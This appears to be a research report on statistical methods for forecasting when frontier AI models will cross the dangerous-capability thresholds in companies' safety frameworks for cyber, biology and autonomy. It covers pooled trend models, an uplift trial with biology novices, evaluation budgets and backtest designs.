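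Evaluators could reduce selection bias in new data by choosing tests before anyone knows the results. They could list the abilities needed for each threat, draw test topics at random from the list, and commit to publishing every score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a related proposal, a checklist for capability evaluations that includes registering the analysis in advance. Randomly drawn topics represent the threats only if the list is reasonably complete. This approach can't correct the existing record, so a pooled model that starts from today's growth rates would still need one of the statistical repairs.

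## Linking benchmark scores to the thresholds in safety frameworks

Most thresholds describe real-world help or harm rather than test scores, so even an unbiased forecast of scores isn't enough to predict when a model will cross one. Someone has to judge which score corresponds to the threshold, and that judgement adds uncertainty.

### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Its thresholds are High and, above that, Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026 version) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated research. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' cyber thresholds, including Google DeepMind's. It lists a cyber capability from an older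 version of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic's current threshold table has no row for cyber.

| Domain | Company and threshold | What a model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats |
| Biology | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophe |
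| Biology | Anthropic, novel weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits new weapons |
| Cyber | OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out novel attacks given only a goal |
| Cyber | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "Sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
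| Autonomy | Anthropic, automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

These descriptions are imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Jackson and colleagues criticise undefined words such as "meaningful" and the use of yes-or-no cut-offs where a probability would fit better. A few companies use numbers. The AI company Magic refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and Meta to vulnerabilities that would take expert teams a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed that figure.

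Anthropic's threshold for automated research also includes a number, a doubling of the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as making two years' normal progress in one. If normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by 81. Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest pace it has observed without them over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. A benchmark trend can help assess whether the pace has doubled, but it can't separate the effect of automation from that of more staff or computing power.

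### How companies declare a crossing

A company can declare that a model has crossed a threshold because it has observed the capability, can't rule it out, or expects it soon. Evaluators rarely rely on one score to decide whether they have observed a capability. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a few tests of its own.

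OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold.

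Anthropic's policy counts the doubling if the company will "observe or expect" it, so the threshold can be crossed on expectation alone. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this option in a securities filing on November 10, basing its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is going.

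These are some of the main statements from the past year:

| Date | Threshold | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI, High cyber | Each new model could reach it | Rising test scores |
| By August 7, 2026 | OpenAI, High cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol is at this level | Evaluation of the model |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI, Critical cyber | Can't rule it out for Astra | Preliminary evaluations and expert assessments |
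| November 9, 2026 | Anthropic, automated research | Mythos 5.2 doesn't meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Assessment of one model |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic, automated research | Met | Expected future models and overall rate of progress |

The December statement was a precaution. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's models had improved from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise in three months, and the company began planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold.

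### Why declared dates are poor ground truth

A forecasting model needs to know when past crossings happened, but these dates record when companies made decisions. A company can declare a crossing before it happens because it expects one, or after it happens because it waited for clear results. Even people with inside access may not be able to tell which occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, almost four months before the declaration. Yet according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

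The disagreement is understandable because the measurements were close to the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own later estimate was roughly twofold, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. Two is almost exactly midway through that interval on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate implies about even odds that the true figure is above two. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

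Thresholds also change. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. OpenAI plans to revise its framework too. A forecast made under one version may have no clear outcome under the next.

If a company declares a threshold crossing because a forecast predicts one, the declaration can't also be evidence that the forecast was right. Anthropic has not published which future models it had in mind or when it expects the acceleration, so outsiders can't check its prediction independently.

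### What novices achieved in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the largest public test of whether models' high scores on biology benchmarks translate into practical help. The laboratory trial involved 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so a weak result can't be due to these filters.

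Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in which to work on five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- growing human cells
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring an amount of RNA

Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing the middle three tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so, and the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

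The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63% (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

Because few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers later fitted a hierarchical model that partially pooled the effect of AI across tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They chose it from four candidates by how well each predicted left-out data. For the main outcome, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical new task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps.

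Pooling therefore changed the estimate for AI from an apparent disadvantage to a probable advantage. This is reasonable in principle, because only nine people achieved the main outcome, while 95 grew cells, which gives much better evidence about the effect of AI. But the tasks may not be exchangeable. AI models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The tasks also depended on one another, since participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus. The pooled estimate is useful evidence of a modest average benefit, but weaker evidence about DNA assembly.

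### Reading danger from knowledge tests

The AI group could use OpenAI's o3, which had beaten most virology experts on troubleshooting questions. A developer that set its biology threshold at expert performance on such a test would have declared the threshold crossed, even though models of the same generation gave novices at most modest help.

The researchers suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although growing cells involves judging their health by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more weren't more successful at growing cells.

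The trial doesn't establish that these models were safe. Its participants were ordinary novices, and better-trained users or better tools could get more from the same models. A trial of this size is also unlikely to detect rare successes. If AI enabled one novice in a thousand to do something otherwise impossible, a group of 77 would have only a 7% chance of including anyone who succeeded. Under one reading of OpenAI's High threshold, even that success rate could count as a crossing.

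A low score on a knowledge test is more informative than a high one. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge probably can't help much, but a model that has it may still not help a novice enough to complete the work. This helps explain why companies often say they can't rule a capability out.

### Predicting uplift from scores

Trials like this take months, and new models arrive much faster. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using existing trials to estimate the uplift from new models. They measure uplift as a ratio,

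U = performance with AI / performance without AI

and predict it from a model's scores on several benchmarks:

U ≈ β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + βₙ × scoreₙ

Each β describes how much uplift changes with the score on one benchmark. Different domains could use different benchmarks. Developers would then run human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passes a set level. The model would also let forecasters turn a forecast of benchmark scores into a forecast of real-world uplift.

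But Vaccaro and colleagues haven't fitted the formula to data, and little data is available. Their review lists nine evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks, only one of them in cyber and none in autonomy. Five of the evaluations report a total of nine ratios, all for biology, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5. A regression with nine benchmarks could match all nine ratios exactly and still be useless for prediction.

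Differences between studies are also about as large as differences between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 on drafting plans to acquire bioweapons in one Anthropic study and 1.5 in a later study, where Claude Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.5. The longest series from a single study covers three models on a virus reconstruction task, with ratios of 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97. Fitting a straight line to three points leaves one degree of freedom, so a 95% interval for the slope extends almost 13 standard errors in each direction.

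Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials to detect a ratio of 5, their example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1.97 to 5 is more than twice the distance between the lowest and highest ratios in that series. A forecast of when uplift will reach 5 therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

The ratio isn't comparable across tasks because its maximum depends on how many people succeed without AI. In the bench trial, 55% of the internet group grew cells, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. For the main outcome, it could have reached 15. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a special warning, but an ordinary regression can't use an infinite value. Modelling the log-odds of success in each group would avoid the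 ceiling but would still need more trials.

For ethical reasons, most studies also use safe substitutes for the dangerous task. The proposal would accept a substitute whose results predict those on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. At 0.25, the prediction errors would still be 87% as large as those from always guessing the average.

### Expert judgement and Bayesian networks

With so few trials, analysts can ask experts where on the ability scale a threshold lies. Each expert gives a probability distribution, and the analysts average the distributions. Suppose one expert's distribution for a biology threshold is centred on 183 and another's on 201, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The averaged distribution is centred on 192, and its standard deviation is about 10 points, mostly because the experts disagree.

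The bench trial also tested expert judgement. Before the results, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the share of participants achieving the main outcome, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so they overestimated success in both groups. This is a reason to give expert estimates wide error bars, though one trial with nine successes is too little evidence to conclude that experts generally exaggerate the danger.

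Jackson and colleagues propose combining expert judgement and test results in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities, such as a model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, and whose links describe how each quantity affects the others. For a capability threshold, the calculation is

P(crossed | scores) = Σ P(crossed | abilities) × P(abilities | scores)

where the sum covers every combination of abilities. Test results mainly inform the second factor, while the first usually depends on expert judgement about what the threshold requires.

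Suppose a cyber threshold requires a model to find a weakness, move through a network and avoid detection, and the model's scores imply an 80% probability that it has each ability. The probability that it has all three is 51% if the abilities are independent and 80% if they always occur together. An analyst who uses a Bayesian network has to state such assumptions, and can update the probability when new results arrive.

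Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with AI-assisted phishing and don't predict when any company's threshold will be crossed. They also want to include attackers' behavior and the resulting harm, which makes sense for estimating risk. But forecasters would then have to predict those too, and a threshold could be crossed because defenses got worse, even if the AI model hadn't changed.

### How an uncertain link widens the crossing date

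Let s_L be the standard error of the threshold's position on the ability scale. If it is independent of the other errors, the earlier formula for the standard error of the crossing date gains one term:

s_T ≈ (1/g) √(s₀² + T² s_g² + s_L²)

Here s₀ and s_g are again the errors in current ability and in the growth rate. The earlier example that combined general ability with a biology deviation had a biology ability of 172, growth of 12.8 points a year and a threshold at 192. If the general trend is known exactly, the standard errors are 2.6 points for ability and 3.6 points a year for growth. The crossing is 1.6 years away, with these standard errors:

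| Uncertainty in the threshold's position | Error in the date with pooled estimates | Error in the date if ability and growth were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 months | None |
| 5 points | 7.5 months | 4.7 months |
| 10 points | 11.0 months | 9.4 months |
| 20 points | 19.6 months | 18.8 months |

Ten points of uncertainty about the threshold is modest. On a test with a slope of 0.12, it is the difference between setting the threshold at a score of 50% and setting it at 77%. Yet with that much uncertainty, knowing ability and growth perfectly would reduce the error in the forecast crossing date only from 11.0 months to 9.4.

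Pooling results from cyber and autonomy can reduce the errors in the estimates of biology ability and growth rate, but it can't show which biology score corresponds to real help for a novice. A human study could estimate that score. If the study's estimate had a standard error of 10 points, combining it with the experts' estimate would reduce s_L to about 7 points and the error in the date to 8.8 months, which is a larger improvement than perfect knowledge of ability and growth rate would give.

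An uncertain link also brings forward the date when a developer can no longer rule out a crossing. Suppose ability and growth are known exactly, and the threshold is estimated at 192 points with a standard error of 10. The chance that the best model has crossed the threshold is about 2% now and rises to 5% in three and a half months and 50% in 19 months. Two companies with the same evidence could therefore declare the crossing more than a year apart if one declares it at a 5% chance and the other at 50%.

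## Testing whether pooled warnings are earlier and better calibrated

No published study appears to have compared pooled and separate forecasts of threshold crossings across cyber, biology and autonomy. The closest studies backtest forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores, simulate detecting a crossing, or check old predictions against what happened. Before we can judge this evidence, we need to define what makes one warning better than another.

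### Earlier at the same false-alarm rate

Any forecaster can warn earlier by warning more readily, so lead times are comparable only between methods with the same false-alarm rate. In the invented example with a slow biology domain, partial pooling gave a false alarm 46% of the time, compared with 11% for biology's own data, so the two methods' lead times are not comparable.

In that example, biology's measured growth rate varied while the cyber and autonomy results stayed fixed. The biology-only alarm sounds when the measured rate is above 2.0 doublings a year, and the pooled alarm sounds when it is above about 1.08. An analyst could get the same alarms without pooling by lowering the trigger on the biology-only forecast from 50% to about 12%. Pooling beats a lower trigger only if the cyber and autonomy results contain information about biology, and testing that requires many cases in which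 those results differ.

A crossing that comes without any warning should count as a lead time of zero. Leaving it out would reward a method that warns only in the easy cases. Lead time beyond what a developer needs should add little, because a developer that needs six months to prepare gains little more from three years' warning. A good measure for that developer is the share of crossings that came with at least six months' warning.

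### When a warning is worth its cost

The right trigger depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let p be the probability of a crossing within the time needed to prepare. Let F be the cost of preparing for a crossing that doesn't come, and M the extra loss from being unprepared for one that does, after subtracting what the preparation would have cost. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F from false alarms, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM from misses. Warning is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

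p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the warning should trigger at a probability of 10%. The 50% trigger in the earlier examples is right only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

The trigger also determines whether pooling changes the decision. In the slow biology example, the chance of a crossing within two years was 11% from biology alone and 48% after partial pooling. A developer with a 10% trigger would warn on either forecast. One that thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm has a 33% trigger and would warn only on the pooled forecast. In the fast biology example, the chance of a crossing within a year was 73% from biology alone and 9% after pooling, so pooling would stop both developers from warning.

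The rule treats the decision as a single choice, but waiting can be worth the delay if evaluators expect an informative result next month. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, and testing calibration requires a score.

### Scoring the whole distribution of dates

With a proper score, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. For a yes-or-no question, a common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

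Suppose the two costs add up to 1, so that the trigger equals F. The average cost of acting on a forecast, over all triggers from 0 to 1, is then half its Brier score. If no crossing comes, a forecast of p causes a false alarm for every developer whose trigger is below p, and the average cost is p²/2. If a crossing comes, the forecast causes a miss for every developer whose trigger is above p, and the average cost is (1 − p)²/2. An analyst who knows roughly which triggers developers use can average over a narrower range. Nguyen and Fithian use scores of this kind, concentrated around probabilities of 50% and 80%, to compare models of task success.

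A forecast of a crossing date answers a whole series of yes-or-no questions, one for each date by which the crossing might have happened. Adding up the Brier scores over time gives

∫ (G(t) − 1[T ≤ t])² dt

where G(t) is the forecast probability of a crossing by time t, T is the actual crossing date, and 1[T ≤ t] is 1 once the crossing has happened and 0 before. The integral stops when the follow-up ends. If no crossing has happened by then, the score uses what is known, which is that the crossing date is later. Statisticians call such a date censored.

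The log score handles censoring too. It is log g(T) for a crossing at time T, where g is the forecast's probability density, and log(1 − G(C)) if there has been no crossing when follow-up ends at time C. In the slow biology example, if biology crossed at 1.8 years, the pooled forecast's density at that date would be 4.5 times the separate forecast's. If two years passed without a crossing, the separate forecast would have assigned that outcome 1.7 times the probability that the pooled forecast did (89% compared with 52%).

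Leaving out thresholds that no model has reached would bias the comparison. The remaining cases would be those where progress was fast, so forecasts that tend to predict crossings too early would look more accurate than they are.

### A backtest on 38 models

The best evidence about sharing information comes from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who backtested six ways to forecast benchmark scores. Two fit an S-shaped curve to predict the score on one benchmark directly from release date or training compute. The other four first forecast a general measure of ability and then convert it to a score. One measure is the first principal component, which is the weighted average of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

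Forecasting scores directly from the release date fits a separate trend to each benchmark. Forecasting them through a general measure of ability is close to complete pooling, because all benchmarks then share one trend in ability and differ only in how ability converts to a score.

The data covered 38 models and six general benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and science knowledge. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. They counted errors only for models that set records. These are the typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points:

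| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When forecasts started from release dates, the shared measures reduced the error by 24% and 34%. When they started from compute, one measure helped a little and the other made the forecasts much worse. These results are encouraging for pooling but fairly weak evidence, since few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months. A forecaster who needs a year's warning can't learn much from accuracy over two months. The backtest also measured errors in predicted scores and didn't include partial pooling.

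### What the 2026 forecasts got right

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on two benchmarks closer to the risk domains, SWE-bench Verified for software and Cybench for cybersecurity. They used release date to predict Elo rating, and Elo rating to predict benchmark score. For each benchmark, they made a "low-elicitation" forecast for models with simple tools and a "high-elicitation" forecast for the best publicly known setups.

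The software outcomes come from Epoch AI's listings. The cyber outcomes are in *Section 3* of a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 77% | 79% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 89% | 100% |

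The software scores fell between the two forecasts, while the cyber scores were well above both. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges, but this doesn't explain the gap, because Opus 4.5 would have scored 78% even if it had failed the other five.

The forecast dates show a similar pattern. Pimpale and colleagues expected software agents with high elicitation to reach 90% around March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April, scored 93.9%, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, another page of the same notes. For Cybench, they expected 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. Opus 4.6 passed 90% in February on the challenges it was given, though it would have fallen just short if it had also been given the other five and failed them.

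Both forecasts used the same trend in Elo ratings, so an error in that trend can't by itself explain why one did much better than the other. The likely cause is the conversion from Elo to Cybench scores. In Pimpale and colleagues' own runs, no model scored above 20% on Cybench, so they had to estimate the curve from its flat lower end. Cyber skills may also have grown faster than general ability, as they seem to have done again later in 2026. A partially pooled model with a separate cyber trend could have allowed for this, but with so few informative scores it would probably have stayed close to the common trend and been late too.

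### Predicting scores for new models

In a larger test of a different question, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicted a new model's missing scores from the few it already had. They collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, describes each model and benchmark with an overall offset and two further factors, so it pools more flexibly than a method based on a single ability.

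The predictions for each of 27 models used only data from earlier releases and a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 percentage points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of the improvement comes from the way error is calculated, which counts the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, the median over all 30 is the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20. The median error on unseen scores is therefore larger than the published figure.

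When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every other benchmark in the target's category, such as all other mathematics tests, they found no clear change in prediction accuracy. But predictions got worse when they removed the benchmarks most strongly correlated with the target. Pooling across domains can therefore work if scores in the other domains are correlated with the target's. It is unknown whether this holds for laboratory biology, because the data come mostly from mathematics, coding, agentic and knowledge tests.

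The method also made better predictions for the newest third of models when it learned from the middle third than when it learned from the oldest third. A pooled forecast that is never refitted would probably become less accurate as models change.

Before anyone runs a particular test on a newly released model, BenchPress could warn an evaluator that the model has probably passed that test's score threshold. That might save a week or two. It can't predict when a future model will pass the threshold, because it needs some of that model's scores first.

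### Detecting a crossing on a small budget

Evaluators can also be late because they can't afford the hardest tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled an evaluator who takes the most severe danger level a model demonstrates as the estimate of its ability. This estimate can never be too high, so it tends to lag. If tests have a constant sensitivity r, the chance of having noticed a crossing once ability is a distance d past the threshold is

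1 − e^(−rd)

With a sensitivity of 1 per doubling, the chance reaches 50% after about 0.7 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is two and a half months after the crossing.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated how a tight budget affects two ways of estimating ability. The simulated models' time horizons doubled every seven months, and an evaluator tested them every three months from 2025 to 2030. The threshold was a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. A full evaluation ranged from tasks a model would pass 90% of the time to tasks it would pass 10% of the time. Tasks twice as long cost twice as much to run, and an evaluator short of money dropped the longest ones first.

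The two estimators were METR's logistic curve and a weighted score, which multiplies the success rate at each difficulty level by the level's difficulty and adds up the results. The logistic curve detected the crossing on time even with much less than the full budget. The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late or missed it, and the misses became more common as the budget shrank.

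For example, suppose tasks come in levels 18 to 22, each twice as long as the one before, and a model exactly at the threshold passes 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of them. Multiplying each pass rate by its level and adding the results gives a score of 48. If the evaluator drops the two hardest levels and keeps 48 as the cut-off, a model must pass about 84% of the remaining tasks to reach it. If the evaluator drops three levels, the highest possible score is 37, so no model can set off the alarm. A logistic curve through the two remaining pass rates, 90% and 70%, still puts the 50% point at about level 19.6, close to the true value of 20.

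The simulation favours the logistic estimator because Bova generated the models' results from logistic curves. Real success rates might not follow that curve on the long tasks that the evaluator dropped. Bova also calculated the lag only for runs in which the evaluator eventually detected the crossing, which makes the weighted score look better than it is. On the other hand, a horizon that was about an hour in early 2025 and doubled every seven months would reach the threshold only in late 2029, so the evaluator may have detected some of the missed crossings if the simulation had run longer.

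The simulation tests estimators within one series of tasks, without pooling across domains, and measures how quickly an evaluator notices a crossing that has already happened. But it suggests that choosing a better estimator for each domain could remove some delays without any assumption about how cyber resembles biology.

### Would pooling have corrected the slow forecasts?

Most recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest behind. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts were Todd's own:

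| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

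Todd traces many of the slow forecasts to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The best 50% time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, 20 months later, it would have grown to about 7 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 32 hours if it doubled every four. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 15 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours, on harder tasks.

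Pooling could have helped with part of this problem. A few months after a change in pace, each domain has only a few new results, so combining results across domains gives a better estimate of the new growth rate. But more tests of the same models couldn't have shown whether the new rate would continue. If every domain had sped up for the same temporary reason, they would all have slowed down together.

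Ho and colleagues give a real example of pooled data sharing the error. Using only data from before September 2024, they extrapolated the trend on their common ability scale. Even with many benchmarks combined, they predicted slightly slower progress over the following year than actually occurred. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 made the predicted progress slower still. They chose the date as a hard case because it was just before the first reasoning models. Every later model that set a record on the scale was a reasoning model.

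Partial pooling can even add to the error. It can delay the warning from a domain that speeds up first, as in the fast biology example, even when the same change will soon reach the others.

Todd also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Fitting a separate trend to each evaluation in log-odds corrects this mistake without pooling. When pooled forecasts beat forecasters' intuitions, the choice of curve may explain some of the improvement, so a test of pooling needs to compare pooled and separate models that use the same curve.

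### Five crossings aren't enough

Of the formal forecasts Todd scored against a personal range, three outcomes fell within the range and two were well above it. That sounds like overconfidence. But suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for five independent crossings. The chance of missing two or more is

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.26

so it happens about 26% of the time. A forecaster whose supposed 80% intervals really contain the truth only 60% of the time would miss at most one of the five about a third of the time, and so could easily pass for calibrated. Telling these two forecasters apart reliably takes around 35 independent crossings. (That gives an 80% chance of catching the overconfident forecaster and at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the calibrated one.)

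Real crossings aren't independent, because one year of fast progress brings many of them forward. If the misses have a correlation of ρ with each other, n crossings contain roughly as much information about calibration as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 35 crossings are worth about three. Todd's forecasts all concern the same period of progress, so the fact that so many were too slow is also much weaker evidence of a general bias than the number of forecasts suggests.

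Zeng and Papailiopoulos could adjust the width of their 90% intervals by checking them against some of their 2,604 known benchmark scores, but nobody has thousands of threshold crossings to check warnings against.

Comparing two methods on the same crossings is easier than judging one alone, because both are scored on the same chance outcomes, but it still takes a lot of data. If pooling improved the log score by an average of 0.2 per crossing, with a standard deviation of 1 between crossings, the 95% interval for the average improvement would typically exclude zero only after about 100 independent crossings. Nguyen and Fithian had a similar problem when comparing statistical models of task success. When they analyzed each of 26 AIs separately, most of the intervals were too wide to show a difference, and the evidence became clear only when they combined the AIs.

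### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would need more crossings than the few official thresholds can produce, so it would use many score thresholds instead. For each cyber, biology and autonomy evaluation, analysts could set thresholds at pass rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, or at time horizons one doubling apart. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months crosses about three such thresholds a year, so ten such series would produce over 30 crossings a year, although these crossings would be closely related.

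The analysts would make forecasts as of a series of past dates, perhaps every three months from early 2024, using only what was public at the time. They would have to exclude later revisions to the data as well as later models. For example, METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and measured older models again, so a forecast dated June 2025 would have to use the old suite and the old measurements. It would also have to include tests that people have since abandoned, or the sample would favour evaluations that turned out to be useful.

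At each date, they would fit four models:

- a separate trend for each evaluation
- complete pooling, with one growth rate for all domains
- partial pooling, with a prior on the between-domain spread τ
- the mixture that lets each domain be either exchangeable or separate

All four models should use the same curves, the same noise model and Bayesian estimation. Otherwise the analysts could mistake the benefit of Bayesian estimation for a benefit of pooling. Bayesian estimation produced most of the improvement in the ecosystem simulation by Brugnara and colleagues. The analysts should also repeat the test with more than one curve, because all four models would share the error if the curve were wrong.

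Whoever runs the test would have to fix the priors before looking at any outcomes, which is hard for people who already know how 2025 and 2026 went. Asking an AI model to choose the priors wouldn't solve the problem, because the model may know the outcomes too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5 predict missing benchmark scores from those of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 when it couldn't, and they suspect that it partly remembered the answers. One defence is to set the priors by a fixed rule, such as using at each date the values that would have forecast best up to then.

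Biology has too few repeated results to provide many crossings for testing forecasts. The analysts could instead take a domain with a good record, such as software, hide all but three or four of its results, and forecast its crossings from those results and the other domains. They could then check the forecasts against the full record. If pooling failed to improve forecasts for software and cyber under these conditions, there would be little reason to trust it in biology. If it succeeded, that would be encouraging, but software and cyber resemble each other more than either resembles laboratory work, so the analysts would still need a separate comparison using the real biology results, however imprecise.

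To compare lead times, the analysts would use the earlier dates to set each method's trigger. They might choose triggers that give false alarms for 10% of the thresholds that models don't reach within six months. On the later dates, they would compare the share of crossings that each method warned of at least six months ahead, and check that the false-alarm rates had stayed similar. They would use the censored log score to compare the full distributions. Forecasts for neighbouring thresholds and dates would be correlated, so the analysts should calculate error bars by resampling whole evaluations and whole periods.

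Results should be reported separately for each domain and for the periods before and after the 2024 acceleration. A lower average error could hide worse forecasts for biology, and a method could forecast well when progress is steady but fail when it accelerates, which is the change that matters most.

Backtests like this can't rule out hindsight completely, so the analysts should also publish forecasts for future crossings and leave them unchanged. Quarterly forecasts from all four models would take little extra work once the backtest was running. By the end of 2027, the analysts would have dozens of outcomes on score thresholds, but probably only a handful on the thresholds in safety frameworks.
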